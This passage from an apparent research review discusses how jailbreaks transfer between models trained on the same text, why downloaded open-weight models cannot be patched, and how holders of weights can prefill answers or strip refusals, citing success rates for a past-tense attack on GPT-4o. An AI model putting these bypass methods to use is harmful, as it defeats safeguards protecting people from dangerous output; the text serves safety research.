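The best jailbreaks mostly still work when a model is retrained on the same text. Chang and colleagues took the 10% of prompts that worked best on one model and tried them on another model trained separately on the same text, where they worked about 93% as often as on the first. The ranking of the best attacks changed, however.

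The largest models in the study had one billion parameters, far fewer than a leading commercial model. The pattern was similar at 150 million and 300 million, but no one knows whether it holds for models hundreds of times larger with much more safety training. Checking would take a lot of computing, since another team used about 15,000 hours on A100 chips to pretrain a seven-billion-parameter model once. The automatic judge also missed many refusals. Its labels gave an average compliance rate of 52.8%, which Chang and colleagues lowered to about 27.8% after checking them. In a smaller test with human labels, models from the same pretraining run were still more alike.

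The study also doesn't explain what happened to Fable 5.1 or Grok 4.5. Their developers changed much more than a random seed, and an outsider can't tell how much of the difference was deliberate.

### Models that no one can patch

The developer of an open-weight model can't patch copies that people have already downloaded. It can release a safer version, but an attacker has no reason to switch. If the attacker keeps the old version and the same settings, even the exact wording of a jailbreak will keep working as often as it did on the first day.

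People who run a model themselves also have options that black-box tests leave out. They can write the first words of the model's answer and let it continue from there. Wei and colleagues had to ask GPT-4 to begin with a cheerful phrase of agreement, which it could refuse to do, but someone with the weights can insert the phrase directly or alter the model to remove its refusals.

The researchers in this section used such models themselves. Timm and colleagues used a jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro to write candidate harmful requests and the sample answers on which they based their marking criteria. They used open-weight models to rate the requests because closed models often refused. Franco used Qwen models that don't refuse requests to write the attacks on Claude.

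DeepSeek-V4-Pro is also one of the three models that gave fewer unsafe answers under attack in the MLCommons benchmark. That result may fairly describe how it handles 11 known jailbreaks from an ordinary user, but it doesn't show what someone with a copy of the model can get it to do.

Hosted models can also stay vulnerable for years if the company keeps an old version running. Fang and colleagues reproduced the past-tense attack on GPT-4o with a success rate of 83.9%, compared with 88% in the original 2024 study. Unlike Meta, which cannot recall Llama 2, OpenAI can withdraw GPT-4o from its service.
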